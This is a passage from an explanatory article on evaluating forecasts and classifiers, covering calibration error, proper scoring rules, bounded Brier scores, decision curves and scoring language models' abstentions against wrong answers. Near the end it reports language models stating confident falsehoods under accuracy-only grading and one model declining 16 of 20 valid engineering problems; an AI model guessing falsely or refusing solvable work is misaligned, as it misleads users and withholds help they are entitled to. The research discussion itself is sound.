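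Real forecasts show the same trade-off. In *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023) separated miscalibration from discrimination in the scores of several agencies and universities that had predicted solar flares a day ahead in 2016 and 2017. When ratings take many different values, each value has too few cases to measure a frequency, so they merged neighbouring ratings while keeping their order. The Korean Space Weather Agency's forecast was well calibrated, with miscalibration of 0.007, but discriminated poorly, at 0.035. The forecast from Trinity College Dublin had more miscalibration (0.034) and more discrimination (0.052). Korea's forecast had the lower, and so better, Brier score, 0.184 against 0.193, but after recalibration Dublin's would be better, at about 0.159 against 0.176. These recalibrated scores are somewhat optimistic because the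 recalibration uses the same flare data as the test.

Miscalibration doesn't hurt every user. A team with c = 0.5 opens all the functions that E rates at 99.9% and none that it rates at 0.1%. It would do the same with the corrected ratings of 92% and 8%. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) argues that in medical decisions, a model that is badly calibrated elsewhere can still support the best decision at c, provided its ratings fall on the right side of c. E's overconfidence can lead to worse decisions only for teams with c below 0.08 or above 0.92.

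### The fault in expected calibration error

Many machine-learning researchers measure calibration with *expected calibration error*, or ECE. They group predictions by stated probability, take the absolute gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. D has an ECE of 0 and E has 0.079. A program that rates all 100 functions at 50% also has an ECE of 0.

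More seriously, although ECE is meant to measure only calibration, it can give a worse score to a forecaster who reports the true probabilities. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) considers cases whose true probabilities are spread at random between one third and two thirds. A forecaster who reports them exactly will almost never give the same number twice. Each group of identical forecasts then contains one case, with an observed frequency of 0 or 1, so the ECE is at least one third, which indicates poor calibration. A forecaster who says 50% every time has an ECE close to zero on a large sample. Even a forecaster who always says slightly more than 50%, and is therefore miscalibrated, gets a better score than the one who reports the true probabilities.

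Researchers usually respond by putting similar probabilities into bins, such as 0.6 to 0.7. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025) show in *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* that binning reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Each bin still contains some sampling noise, and the total noise grows roughly with the square root of the number of bins. With 100 bins, the truthful forecaster's error from noise alone is about ten times that of a forecaster who puts every prediction in one bin.

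The number of bins can also change which model looks best. Lu and colleagues measured the calibration of image classifiers trained on different amounts of data, using five bins and then 2,000. The relationship between calibration error and the quality of the predictions reversed, although the models and test images were the same. An evaluator who picks a model by ECE may therefore pick a less informative one, even if no one is gaming the score.

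A fairly simple fix works when all the predictions are made before anyone sees the outcomes. It sums the errors (stated probability minus outcome) within each bin and squares each bin's total, instead of averaging absolute gaps. It then adds the squares and divides by the square of the number of cases. On average, the result is a penalty for bias plus a noise term that the forecaster can't influence, so no report does better than the true probabilities. Hartline and colleagues also propose a version with two bins, averaged over every possible boundary between them. Both measures still tend to zero on large samples for a forecast that always states the overall rate, so they can supplement a Brier score but not replace it.

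For forecasts made one after another, the repair can't be complete. A weather forecaster might face a period with a 50% chance of rain each day, then a period that is certain to be dry, then one that is certain to be wet. If it rains on more than half the days in the first period, the forecaster can say 50% on some of the dry days until exactly half of the days with that forecast have had rain. The ECE is then zero, although the forecaster lied on some days. Gokul, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction*, proved that any measure that reliably separates calibrated from miscalibrated forecasts will sometimes reward a lie in this setting. They also constructed measures for which the possible gain from lying shrinks almost exponentially with the number of forecasts, so the theorem isn't a serious problem in practice. The Brier score and log loss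 don't have this weakness, because each forecast is scored separately and can't make up for an earlier one.

### Choosing a proper score means choosing weights

E has a better Brier score than D (0.080 against 0.090), but D has a better log loss (0.325 against 0.554). Both scores are strictly proper and use the same 100 functions, so neither result is a mistake.

The disagreement comes from the cost ratios. At any c between 0.08 and 0.92, E is the better detector, because users of either detector open the highly rated functions and skip the rest, and E makes eight errors to D's ten. Outside that range, D is better. For the software team, a false alarm wastes one hour and a miss wastes 19, so c = 0.05. D rates even its low-rated functions at 10%, so the engineers open them all and waste 50 hours on sound code. E rates its 50 low-rated functions at 0.1%, so the engineers skip them and miss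 four flaws. Those misses waste 76 hours and false alarms waste another four, for a total of 80. Log loss, which ranks D higher, is therefore right for this team, while the Brier score, which ranks E higher, is right for a team with c = 0.2.

Proper scores also disagreed about the solar flare forecasts. Korea's forecast beat Dublin's on the Brier score but had an infinite log loss. Dimitriadis and colleagues plot each forecast's decision loss against the cost ratio in a Murphy diagram. Dublin's forecast had the lower loss at cost ratios up to about 0.30, and Korea's had the lower loss above 0.50. The forecast from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration had a lower loss than Korea's at every cost ratio, and when that happens, all proper scores rank the two forecasts the same way. It is sensible to draw the diagram before choosing a score, because it may show that the choice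 doesn't affect the ranking.

Log loss becomes infinite if even one outcome occurs that was given a probability of zero. The economist Reinhard Selten complained in 1998 that log loss treats such a mistake as "an unforgivable sin" and thought this value judgement unacceptable. Evaluators can avoid infinite scores by capping the probabilities, but the choice of cap is also arbitrary. The worst possible error gives a loss of 6.9 with a cap of 99.9%, and 13.8 with a cap of 99.9999%. Selten's objection is convincing for ordinary decisions, where nobody acts differently at 0.1% and 0.0001%. It is weaker for a disaster that people would pay to prevent even at odds of one in 100,000. If they relied on a forecast of zero, they would do nothing, and the Brier score hardly distinguishes that forecast from one of 0.1%.

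A proper score lets an evaluator proceed without knowing the cost ratio c, but only by assuming how much each possible value of c matters. The Brier score assumes they all matter equally, which puts half of its weight on ratios above 0.5, where a false alarm is worse than a miss. Hardly any team looking for security flaws would agree with that weighting. Such a team can set the weight to zero above 0.5. The resulting rule is still proper but no longer strictly proper, because it gives ratings of 60% and 90% the same score.

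## What can be done when costs are known only within a range?

A hospital may not know exactly how much worse a missed infection is than an unnecessary course of antibiotics, but still be sure that it is between 4 and 19 times as bad. That puts the cost ratio c between 0.05 and 0.20. The Brier score weights all cost ratios from 0 to 1 equally, so 85% of its weight falls outside the hospital's range.

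*The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* (Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers, 2017) shows that relying on the Brier score can lead to bad choices. One of its examples is surgery for a cancer that may have spread to nearby lymph nodes. Removing the nodes is relatively harmless, but leaving cancerous ones behind leads to a recurrence. A fifth of the patients have cancer in their nodes. The hospital can use a sensitive test, use a specific test, or skip testing and treat all patients alike.

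| Per 1,000 patients | Cancers found | Cancers missed | False alarms | Brier score | Net benefit at c = 0.05 | Net benefit at c = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive test | 190 | 10 | 400 | 0.41 | 0.169 | 0.090 |
| Specific test | 100 | 100 | 40 | 0.14 | 0.098 | 0.090 |
| Remove everyone's nodes | 200 | 0 | 800 | 0.80 | 0.158 | 0 |
| Remove no one's nodes | 0 | 200 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |

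These Brier scores treat each test result as a forecast of 0 or 1. The specific test has the best score although it misses half of the cancers, and operating on no one scores better than the sensitive test. If the hospital converts the test results into calibrated probabilities, the gap between the two tests shrinks, but the specific test still scores better (0.117 against 0.139). The sensitive test has the higher net benefit at every c in the range below 0.20, and the two tie at 0.20.

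Assel and colleagues picked scenarios in which they expected the Brier score to fail, so their examples don't show how often it picks the wrong test. They also acknowledge that they didn't try variants that penalize the two errors differently. They object to using the standard score to decide whether clinicians should adopt a test, but not to using it as a general measure of forecasts, and the example is convincing support for that objection.

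### Decision curves

Instead, they recommend *decision curve analysis*, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006. It plots net benefit against the threshold over the whole plausible range. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) explains it with a hypothetical study of men with high levels of PSA, a blood marker for prostate cancer. Ten per cent of them have a high-grade cancer that early treatment would help, and the decision is whether to do a biopsy.

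The analyst first chooses the range of thresholds. In this example it ends at 20%, because Vickers and colleagues think it unreasonable for anyone to demand a higher risk than that before accepting a biopsy. The analyst then calculates the net benefit at each threshold in the range. The threshold determines both which men get a biopsy and the weight of an unnecessary biopsy, which is 1/9 of a found cancer at a threshold of 10%. Finally, the analyst adds lines showing the net benefit of doing a biopsy on everyone and on no one, since a model that can't beat both isn't worth using.

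For a simple test with a sensitivity of 40% and a specificity of 90%, three points on the curves are:

| Threshold | Biopsy everyone | Biopsy men with a positive test | Biopsy no one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.053 | 0.035 | 0 |
| 10% | 0 | 0.030 | 0 |
| 20% | −0.125 | 0.018 | 0 |

The first two curves cross at about 6.9%. A man who would accept more than 13 or 14 unnecessary biopsies to find one cancer should therefore skip the test and have the biopsy. The study also has a prediction model based on several markers, and the model's curve is the highest at every threshold above 2% or 3%. At 10%, using the model is equivalent to avoiding about 40 unnecessary biopsies per 100 men without missing any high-grade cancers. Since few patients would want a biopsy at a risk below 3%, the hospital can adopt the model without asking each man for his exact threshold.

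If the curves cross well inside the range, Vickers and colleagues would usually conclude that the model's benefit is unproven, or that the model is useful only for people with certain preferences.

They also warn against using the curve to choose the threshold. *Development and validation of prediction models for diabetic retinopathy* made a similar mistake. It defined the reasonable range of thresholds as the interval between the points where the model's curve crosses the lines for treating everyone and treating no one. The model beats both default policies inside that interval by construction, so the comparison could not have shown otherwise.

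### Scoring only the plausible range

Someone comparing 20 models may still want one number for each. Flores and colleagues answer Assel's objection with a *bounded Brier score*, which averages the decision loss only over cost ratios between a lower limit a and an upper limit b. The calculation has four steps:

1. Clip each forecast to the range. With limits of 0.05 and 0.20, a forecast of 0.5 becomes 0.20, a forecast of 0.02 becomes 0.05, and a forecast of 0.1 stays as it is.
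2. Take the squared difference between the clipped forecast and the outcome (1 or 0).
3. Subtract the squared difference between the clipped outcome and the real outcome. This is the penalty that even a perfect forecast would get from clipping.
4. Divide by 2(b − a) to get the average loss. (Flores and colleagues omit the 2 from their formula, which again doubles the scores without changing any ranking.)

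For example, suppose a model forecasts a probability of 0.5 or 0.9 for an event that doesn't occur. Both forecasts become 0.20, so both get a loss of (0.20² − 0.05²)/0.30, or 0.125. The ordinary Brier score would be 0.25 for the first forecast and 0.81 for the second.

| Forecast | After clipping | Loss if the event occurs | Loss if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.875 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.567 | 0.025 |
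| 0.50 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 0.90 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.125 |

The equal losses make sense because every user in the range would act on a forecast of either 0.5 or 0.9, so both forecasts lead to the same false alarm.

This is also why the bounded score is proper but not strictly proper. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.6 gets the best expected score by reporting 0.6 or any other value of at least 0.20, because all of these reports lead every user in the range to the same decision. If the forecaster believes the probability is 0.10, only a report of 0.10 is best, because a different report would lead some users in the range to the wrong decision.

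With the same limits, the average losses in the lymph-node example are 0.059 for the sensitive test, 0.093 for the specific test, 0.100 for operating on everyone and 0.175 for operating on no one. The sensitive test now comes first, as Assel and colleagues think it should.

Flores and colleagues also reran the original simulation, which included prediction models as well as tests, and reported that the bounded ranking closely follows net benefit at 5%. Part of the rerun looks faulty, because the well-calibrated model has a worse Brier score (0.17) than a version of it that underestimates risk (0.15). That shouldn't happen with a proper score and a million simulated patients. The problem doesn't affect the results for the two tests or the default policies.

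The *bounded log loss* uses the same clipping and subtraction but spreads its weight evenly over the log-odds of c, ln(c/(1 − c)). About half of its weight then falls on cost ratios between 0.05 and 0.10, compared with a third for the bounded Brier score. If the hospital had to choose between the specific test and operating on everyone, the test would have the better bounded Brier score, but operating on everyone would have the better bounded log loss (0.088 against 0.093). The two policies tie at a c of about 0.12, so the choice depends on whether the true ratio is more likely to be above or below that, which can't be determined from the limits alone.

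### The breast cancer case

Flores and colleagues tested their scores on models that predict breast cancer. Doctors can prescribe the drug tamoxifen to women at high risk, but guidelines differ on what counts as high. An older standard sets the threshold at 1.66%, the US Preventive Services Task Force recommends 3%, and 2% is also common in the literature. They compared two logistic regressions, one with and one without breast density as a predictor, and two models made with XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. One of the XGBoost models used an internal decision threshold of 2% during training.

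| Model | AUC | Brier score | Log loss | Bounded Brier score, 1.66%–3% | Bounded log loss, 1.66%–3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, without density | 0.601 | 0.0263 | 0.156 | 0.000662 | 0.0153 |
| Logistic, with density | 0.606 | 0.0263 | 0.156 | 0.000662 | 0.0153 |
| XGBoost, standard | 0.574 | 0.0263 | 0.155 | 0.000662 | 0.0153 |
| XGBoost, 2% threshold | 0.591 | 0.0415 | 0.193 | 0.000545 | 0.0123 |

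The modified XGBoost model clearly has the worst Brier score and log loss, but it is the best by about a fifth on both bounded scores. Flores and colleagues report that this result holds under moderate changes to the limits. As the range widens towards 0 to 1, the model's heavy losses at higher cost ratios eventually put it last.

The case shows that the range can change which model scores best, but it is weaker evidence that the best-scoring model is a good one. The other three models have identical bounded scores despite their different AUCs, which suggests that they put almost every woman's risk below 1.66%, so a doctor following them would treat almost no one. The published bounded scores appear to be totals that have not been divided by the width of the range. If so, prescribing tamoxifen to every woman would score at most 0.000624 on the bounded Brier score and 0.0137 on the bounded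 log loss, which is better than the three standard models and at most about 15% worse than the modified one.

The modified model's advantage may also come only from its higher ratings. Both logistic regressions rank the women slightly better, and recalibrating them might remove that advantage.

### Other ways to use a range

Hand's H measure replaces the hard limits with a smooth set of weights on c. For experts who can offer a best guess, g, Hand and Anagnostopoulos suggest weights that follow a Beta distribution with parameters (k − 2)g + 1 and (k − 2)(1 − g) + 1, which peaks at g and gets narrower as k rises. They reason that people usually care more about missing a case when cases are rare, so their revised default sets g to the prevalence, with k = 3. In credit-card fraud, for example, a false alarm may lead to a phone call, while a missed fraud may cost thousands of dollars.

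The peak can be misleading, though. With g = 0.05 and k = 3, the average cost ratio is 0.35, and about 27% of the weight lies above 0.5, where a false alarm is worse than a miss. With k = 50 the average falls to 0.068, but few doctors could say whether their uncertainty corresponds to a k of 3 or 50. *Weighted Brier Score* (Zhu, Zheng and Chan, 2024) also uses Beta weights. One such weighting, Beta(2,8), peaks at 0.125, the middle of the hospital's range, yet 44% of its weight lies above 0.20. Flores and colleagues prefer limits because experts can state them more easily. The drawback is an abrupt cutoff, since a ratio of 0.20 counts fully and 0.21 not at all.

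*Minimax regret* does not require weights. For each c in the range, the evaluator finds how much more each model loses than the best available option, then picks the model whose largest excess loss is smallest. In the choice between the specific lymph-node test and operating on everyone, the test loses 0.057 more at c = 0.05, while operating on everyone loses 0.072 more at c = 0.20, so the evaluator picks the test. If the hospital lowers its upper limit from 0.20 to 0.18, the excess loss from operating on everyone drops to 0.055, and the evaluator picks that option instead.

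The ranking by bounded Brier score reverses at the same point. With only two options and fixed flags, the bounded Brier score and minimax regret always agree, because the gap between the options changes linearly with c. They can disagree when there are more options or when the models give probabilities. Minimax regret then depends only on each option's worst point in the range, so one carelessly chosen limit can decide the result.

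*Minimax Classifier for Uncertain Costs* (2012) minimises the worst total cost instead of the worst regret. This suits a user who must stay within a budget. For other users, it gives too much weight to scenarios in which every model has a high cost.

Another option is to average net benefit over the range, as *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers* does for models that screen for opioid misuse. This is equivalent to dividing the decision loss at each c by 1 − c before averaging, which gives more weight to losses at higher c. The difference is modest between 0.05 and 0.20, but over the opioid study's range of 0.05 to 0.50, a loss at the top counts nearly twice as much as the same loss at the bottom. Flores and colleagues also object that net benefit assigns a fixed value to each correctly treated patient, even though patients who dread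 the treatment gain less from it.

Evaluators can avoid these weighting choices by publishing the whole curve. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* plots thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95 but draws conclusions only from 0.05 to 0.30, a range fixed in advance. The full plot lets readers with other preferences see how the model would do for them. If two models' curves cross, however, neither is better at every threshold, and an organisation that must buy one model for many users will still need some kind of average.

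### How users will set the threshold

The bounded scores assume that users will eventually know their own cost ratio, set the threshold at that ratio and use the model's probabilities without adjusting them. If users set the threshold in another way, a different model may be better, as Hernández-Orallo and colleagues found with their naive Bayes model and decision tree.

The first two columns below follow their results, and the third adapts each metric to a limited range of costs.

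| How users set the threshold | Metric if every c is equally likely | Metric if c lies in a range |
|---|---|---|
| They keep a fixed threshold | Accuracy | Expected cost at the average c in the range |
| They set it at their own c | Brier score | Bounded Brier score |
| They find the best threshold for their c | Brier score after recalibration | Bounded Brier score after recalibration |
| They flag a share of cases that depends on c | AUC | Average expected cost at the shares they would flag |

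The third row gives a lower limit on the loss, because it assumes that users can find the best threshold for the test cases themselves. The H measure makes the same assumption, so it doesn't penalize a model for bad calibration. In the breast cancer case, the standard models might score much better on the H measure than on the bounded Brier score, but a doctor who applies a 2% threshold to the models' raw ratings wouldn't get that benefit.

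Some users will never learn their exact c. If a hospital thinks every value of c between 0.05 and 0.20 is equally likely and expects to learn nothing more, it should act on any risk above the average, 0.125. It can compare models by their expected cost at that single threshold and doesn't need a bounded score.

### Who should choose the range

The range is a judgement about harms, so it should come from people who understand those harms. In *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019) suggest asking how many false positives someone would tolerate to find one true positive, and getting sensible upper and lower limits. In their example of surgery for ovarian cancer, tolerating 16 unnecessary operations per cancer found gives a threshold of 1/17, or about 6%. Someone very worried about missing a cancer might accept a threshold as low as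 1%. The upper limit for a serious illness rarely exceeds 50%, because missing a case is usually worse than a false alarm. Doctors and patients often give different answers, and Wynants and colleagues hold that the patients' views ultimately matter more. For a code checker, the same question would go to the engineers who have to open the files and repair the missed flaws.

A statistician can't tell from the test data how much worse one kind of error is than the other. In the ovarian cancer data, a threshold of 31% gives the fewest total errors, but choosing it means treating an unnecessary operation as almost half as bad as a missed cancer. At that threshold the model detects 88% of cancers, compared with 98% at a threshold of 6%.

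If the range is too wide, implausible cost ratios again affect the ranking, which was Assel's objection. A range that is too narrow or in the wrong place is more dangerous, because the bounded score leaves out what happens outside it. The modified breast cancer model looks best at thresholds between 1.66% and 3%, but a clinic using its ratings to decide on surgery would need a much higher threshold, where the model could do far worse than the standard ones. An evaluator can guard against this by fixing the range before seeing any results, then recalculating the scores with each limit moved and publishing the curve beyond both limits.

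## How should a wrong answer be scored against "I don't know"?

The metrics so far apply to systems that flag a case or estimate its probability. A system that answers questions in words can also decline to answer, and the evaluator has to decide how to score that.

Suppose a correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero and an error loses L points. (L is the penalty λ from the comparison of models A and B.) If an answer has a probability p of being correct, giving it has an expected score of

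p − (1 − p) × L,

which is above zero when

p > L/(1 + L) = t.

This t is the *confidence target*, which is 0.75 when L = 3. An answer with an 80% chance of being right then scores 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points on average. An answer with a 70% chance scores −0.2 on average, so the system should abstain.

| Penalty for an error, L | 0 | 1/4 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence target, t | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

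The target is equivalent to the cost ratio c. A wrong answer is a false alarm with penalty L, and withholding a correct answer is a miss with penalty 1, so c = L/(L + 1).

Some evaluators pay t points for abstaining and nothing for an error, which creates the same incentive. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, give 1 − t for a correct answer, −t for an error and zero for abstaining. On their scale, the average score has a simple form. If *coverage* is the share of questions the system answers, the score is

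coverage × (accuracy on answered questions − t).

Model B answered 60 of its 100 questions and got 55 right, an accuracy of 92% on the questions it answered. A system that never answers scores zero, so Model B beats it at any target below 0.92. Model A answered every question with 60% accuracy, so it scores below zero once the target passes 0.6.

This rule predates language models. In 1970, C. K. Chow analysed the trade-off between errors and rejected cases in pattern recognition, where the best policy is to accept a case only if its probability of being correct exceeds a threshold set by how bad errors are relative to rejections. Some exams apply the same idea by penalizing wrong answers or giving partial credit for blanks. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) lists among them India's JEE, NEET and GATE and earlier versions of the American SAT and GRE. If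 a test has five options per question and deducts a quarter of a point for an error, the threshold is 0.2. A blind guess then gains nothing on average, but a student who can rule out one option should guess.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Under accuracy, L is zero, so the target is also zero and any answer with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, think this is one reason language models still state falsehoods confidently. Developers use benchmark scores to choose between models and training methods, and a method that increases "I don't know" answers often lowers accuracy. Web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because the model still won't find answers to some questions.

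*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reviewed ten benchmarks from four popular leaderboards. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", including the science test GPQA, the software-repair test SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies from 1 to 10. Its instructions suggest 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help the user, but 5 or 6 for a fair reply with factual errors, so a made-up answer may still score higher than "I don't know".

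The review is small, dates from June 2025 and covers only the most prominent tests. HELM, one of the four sources, includes other tests in which "can't tell" is sometimes the correct answer. But the selection seems fair for this argument, which is about the scores that developers compete on.

Two OpenAI models illustrate the effect on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong. Both abstained on the rest. o4-mini has the higher accuracy, but GPT-5-mini scores higher if each error loses more than about 0.08 points, and few users would set the penalty lower than that.

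### Stating the rule in the prompt

Kalai and colleagues propose an *open rubric*, in which the prompt tells the system how the evaluator will score correct answers, errors and abstentions. They don't claim to know the right penalty for errors, which depends on the question, but stating the penalty lets the evaluator test whether the system adjusts to it. One model could then score best at every penalty. If the penalty is unstated, a model that guesses more often tends to score best when the penalty is low, and one that abstains more often tends to score best when it is high.

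The preprint suggests targets of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, though it misprints the penalty for 0.75 as 2 instead of 3. It also recommends adding the instructions to established benchmarks, because developers have paid little attention to separate tests for hallucination.

Kalai and colleagues tested a consistency check on SimpleQA with four models to see whether open rubrics would change which methods look worth adopting. Each model answered every question twice and compared its two answers. It gave the first answer if they agreed and abstained otherwise. The arrows in the table point from the score without the check to the score with it.

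| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | Score at L = 1, no rule stated | Accuracy, told to guess | Score at L = 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

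The check lowers ordinary accuracy for all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With an open rubric, it raises every score. The gains in the "told to guess" column, however, come from having a second attempt. Abstaining is pointless there, so the model picked the better of its two answers instead.

The second column complicates the case for open rubrics. The check also comes out ahead, by at least as much, when the models are not told about the penalty, so the penalty alone is enough to reverse the verdict on the check. Stating the rule mainly changes how the models behave without the check. Grok 4's score at L = 1 rises from 0.02 to 0.22. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rises from 0.37 to 0.46 when the prompt tells it to guess, so its ordinary accuracy had understated what it knew. GPT-5-mini likewise overtakes o4-mini, 21.8% to 20.2%, when both are told to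 guess.

Without the check, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9. With one exception, they abstained more as the target rose, but not enough. When the prompt set a target of 0.75, fewer than 75% of the answers they gave were right.

### Do models follow a stated target?

Giving a model a rule for when to abstain may make it abstain more without making it follow the rule. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, distinguished between these effects in 12 checkpoints (saved versions) of open models that are small by current standards, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The prompts used Kalai and colleagues' wording, with or without an extra line telling the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain".

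| Average abstention rate | No rule stated | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At a target of 0.75, the extra line in the prompt raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With the line, raising the target from 0.5 to 0.9 reduced abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Without it, the same change reduced abstention by 5.5 points, when it should have increased it. An evaluator who tested only the prompt with the line and a target of 0.9 might have concluded that the models were abstaining because the target was high.

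A model that already abstains on 93% of questions has little room to abstain more, but Moon also tested four models that abstained on only 38% to 66% with the line. The higher target raised their rates by at most 3.4 points.

If a model's estimate of its chances of being right stays the same, it can't sensibly decline a question at a target of 0.5 and answer it at 0.9. Without the extra line, models made reversals of this kind on an average of 13.5% of questions, and one checkpoint did so on 40%. Moon then told the models the probability that their answer was correct, so that they only had to compare two numbers. They averaged 0.037 on a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the target.

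Larger models did somewhat better at comparing the two numbers, but this hardly affected their answers. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 on the comparison, yet with the extra line its abstention rate rose by only about three percentage points between targets of 0.5 and 0.9. A 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo abstained on 79% or 80% of questions at every target.

The evidence on commercial models is mixed. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) penalized ten models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, between 0.1 and 100 points per error. The confidence target therefore ranged from 9% to 99%, but the models still answered almost every question. Telling them to decide based on their own confidence made almost no difference. Moon cites a study by Kumaran and colleagues in which large models abstained more at higher targets, though GPT-4o declined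 47% of questions at a target of only 10%.

The reward for abstaining may matter more than the penalty for errors. It was the strongest influence in *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026), which told the model how it would be scored, asked for its confidence and gave it some principles about honesty. The main prompt offered one point for a correct answer, took one off for an error and gave 0.4 for abstaining, so answering was worthwhile only above a 70% chance of being right. GPT-5-mini answered 56% of a set of questions about obscure facts, and 64.5% of those answers were right, up from 47% without the prompt. Under the announced scoring rule, it would still have scored higher by always abstaining.

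Newer models can react strongly to a stated penalty. In *Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits*, Yang and Wang (October 2026) gave models engineering problems, some of them physically impossible, such as a disk spinning faster than its burst speed. When the prompt set a nine-point penalty for an error and a score of zero for "cannot solve", Claude Opus 4.8 rejected all 18 impossible disks, up from 5, and no valid ones. But Claude Haiku 5.5 declined 16 of 20 valid beam problems under the same prompt.

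Yang and Wang note that their prompt combines a payoff with a reminder that the model can decline. They used only one penalty, so Opus 4.8 may have responded to the reminder, as Moon's small models did. Together, the results suggest that some large models adjust in the right direction, but none has been shown to match its answers to the target. Testing this requires varying the penalty while keeping the rest of the prompt unchanged.

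### Penalties applied afterwards

People rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be before it answers, as Kalai and colleagues concede. This is the best reason to leave the scoring rule out of the prompt. An evaluator can instead collect ordinary answers and penalize the wrong ones afterwards.

*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (Do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) did this with three commercial products that look up answers in a customer's documents. The products were never given the scoring rule.

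| Product | L = 1 | L = 2 | L = 4 | L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.925 | 0.904 | 0.862 | 0.757 |
| Gemini | 0.916 | 0.875 | 0.793 | 0.588 |
| CustomGPT.ai | 0.840 | 0.815 | 0.767 | 0.645 |

Gemini almost never abstained, and it drops from second place to third between L = 4 and L = 9. The published rates imply that the drop happens near L = 5.6, or a target of about 0.85.

All three researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, and one of their scoring rules affects the ranking. For 18 of the 1,000 questions, the documents didn't contain the answer, and the researchers counted any answer to these as an error, even if it was true. Without that rule, Gemini would lead OpenAI at L = 1, by about 0.938 to 0.929. The rule makes sense for a buyer who wants answers only from the company's own files, but not for one who just wants correct answers. The OpenAI and Gemini products also had a prompt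 telling them how to decline, while CustomGPT.ai's did not.

AA-Omniscience only partly states its rule. Jackson and colleagues tell models to answer only if confident, but don't specify a threshold. The one-point penalty for a wrong answer implies a threshold of 50%, so a model that takes "confident" to mean 90% sure will lose points by withholding answers that are probably right.

In the first results, from November 2025, a model that abstained on every question would have come fourth out of 36. The current leader, Claude Fable 5.2, has an accuracy of 79% and a score of 67, which implies about 12 wrong answers per 100 questions. It would therefore beat a model that always abstains at any penalty below about 6.6 points per wrong answer. But this comparison depends on which questions are included. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, and most models'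 scores fell although the models hadn't changed.

Instead of this score, the company's Intelligence Index uses accuracy (10% of the total) and one minus the hallucination rate (5%), a combination that can lower a model's score for getting more answers right. Claude Fable 5.2 has about nine partial answers or abstentions per 100 questions. If one of those nine became a correct answer, accuracy would add 0.10 points to the index. But the hallucination rate, which is the share of non-correct responses that are wrong answers, would rise from 12/21 to 12/20, and the index would lose 0.14 points. This can't happen under a rule that adds up points question by question.

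Evaluators should decide whether to state the target based on how people will use the system. A company that builds a model into its own software can put a target in the instructions, so an open rubric tests something the company can use. For a public chatbot, a penalty applied afterwards is closer to what users will experience, and the evaluator should choose L to suit the questions those users ask.

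A developer can also use separate software to show an answer only if its estimated chance of being right exceeds t. When Wang and colleagues applied the confidence threshold implied by the penalty to ten models' stated confidence on Humanity's Last Exam, every model's score improved but stayed below zero at high penalties. Terven and colleagues trained a separate selector to judge the answers of Qwen3-14B. On trivia questions like those in its training data, the selector had 31% coverage and a 14.5% error rate among answers, compared with 20% and 23% for a simpler filter. On a second set of questions, it did worse than always abstaining. These methods need a good numerical estimate of confidence, which is hard to get for unfamiliar questions.

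### What to report

Neither accuracy nor an error rate alone shows both how often a system answers and how often it is wrong, so an evaluator should report coverage, accuracy on the answered questions, and scores at several targets. The table gives these figures for the two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, with no scoring rule in the prompt. Scores are in points per 100 questions on Terven and colleagues' scale.

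| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini | Always abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 36.8% | 97.4% | 0% |
| Accuracy on answered questions | 43% | 21% | undefined |
| Score at t = 0 (accuracy) | 16.0 | 20.6 | 0 |
| Score at t = 0.5 | −2.4 | −28.1 | 0 |
| Score at t = 0.75 | −11.6 | −52.5 | 0 |
| Score at t = 0.9 | −17.1 | −67.1 | 0 |

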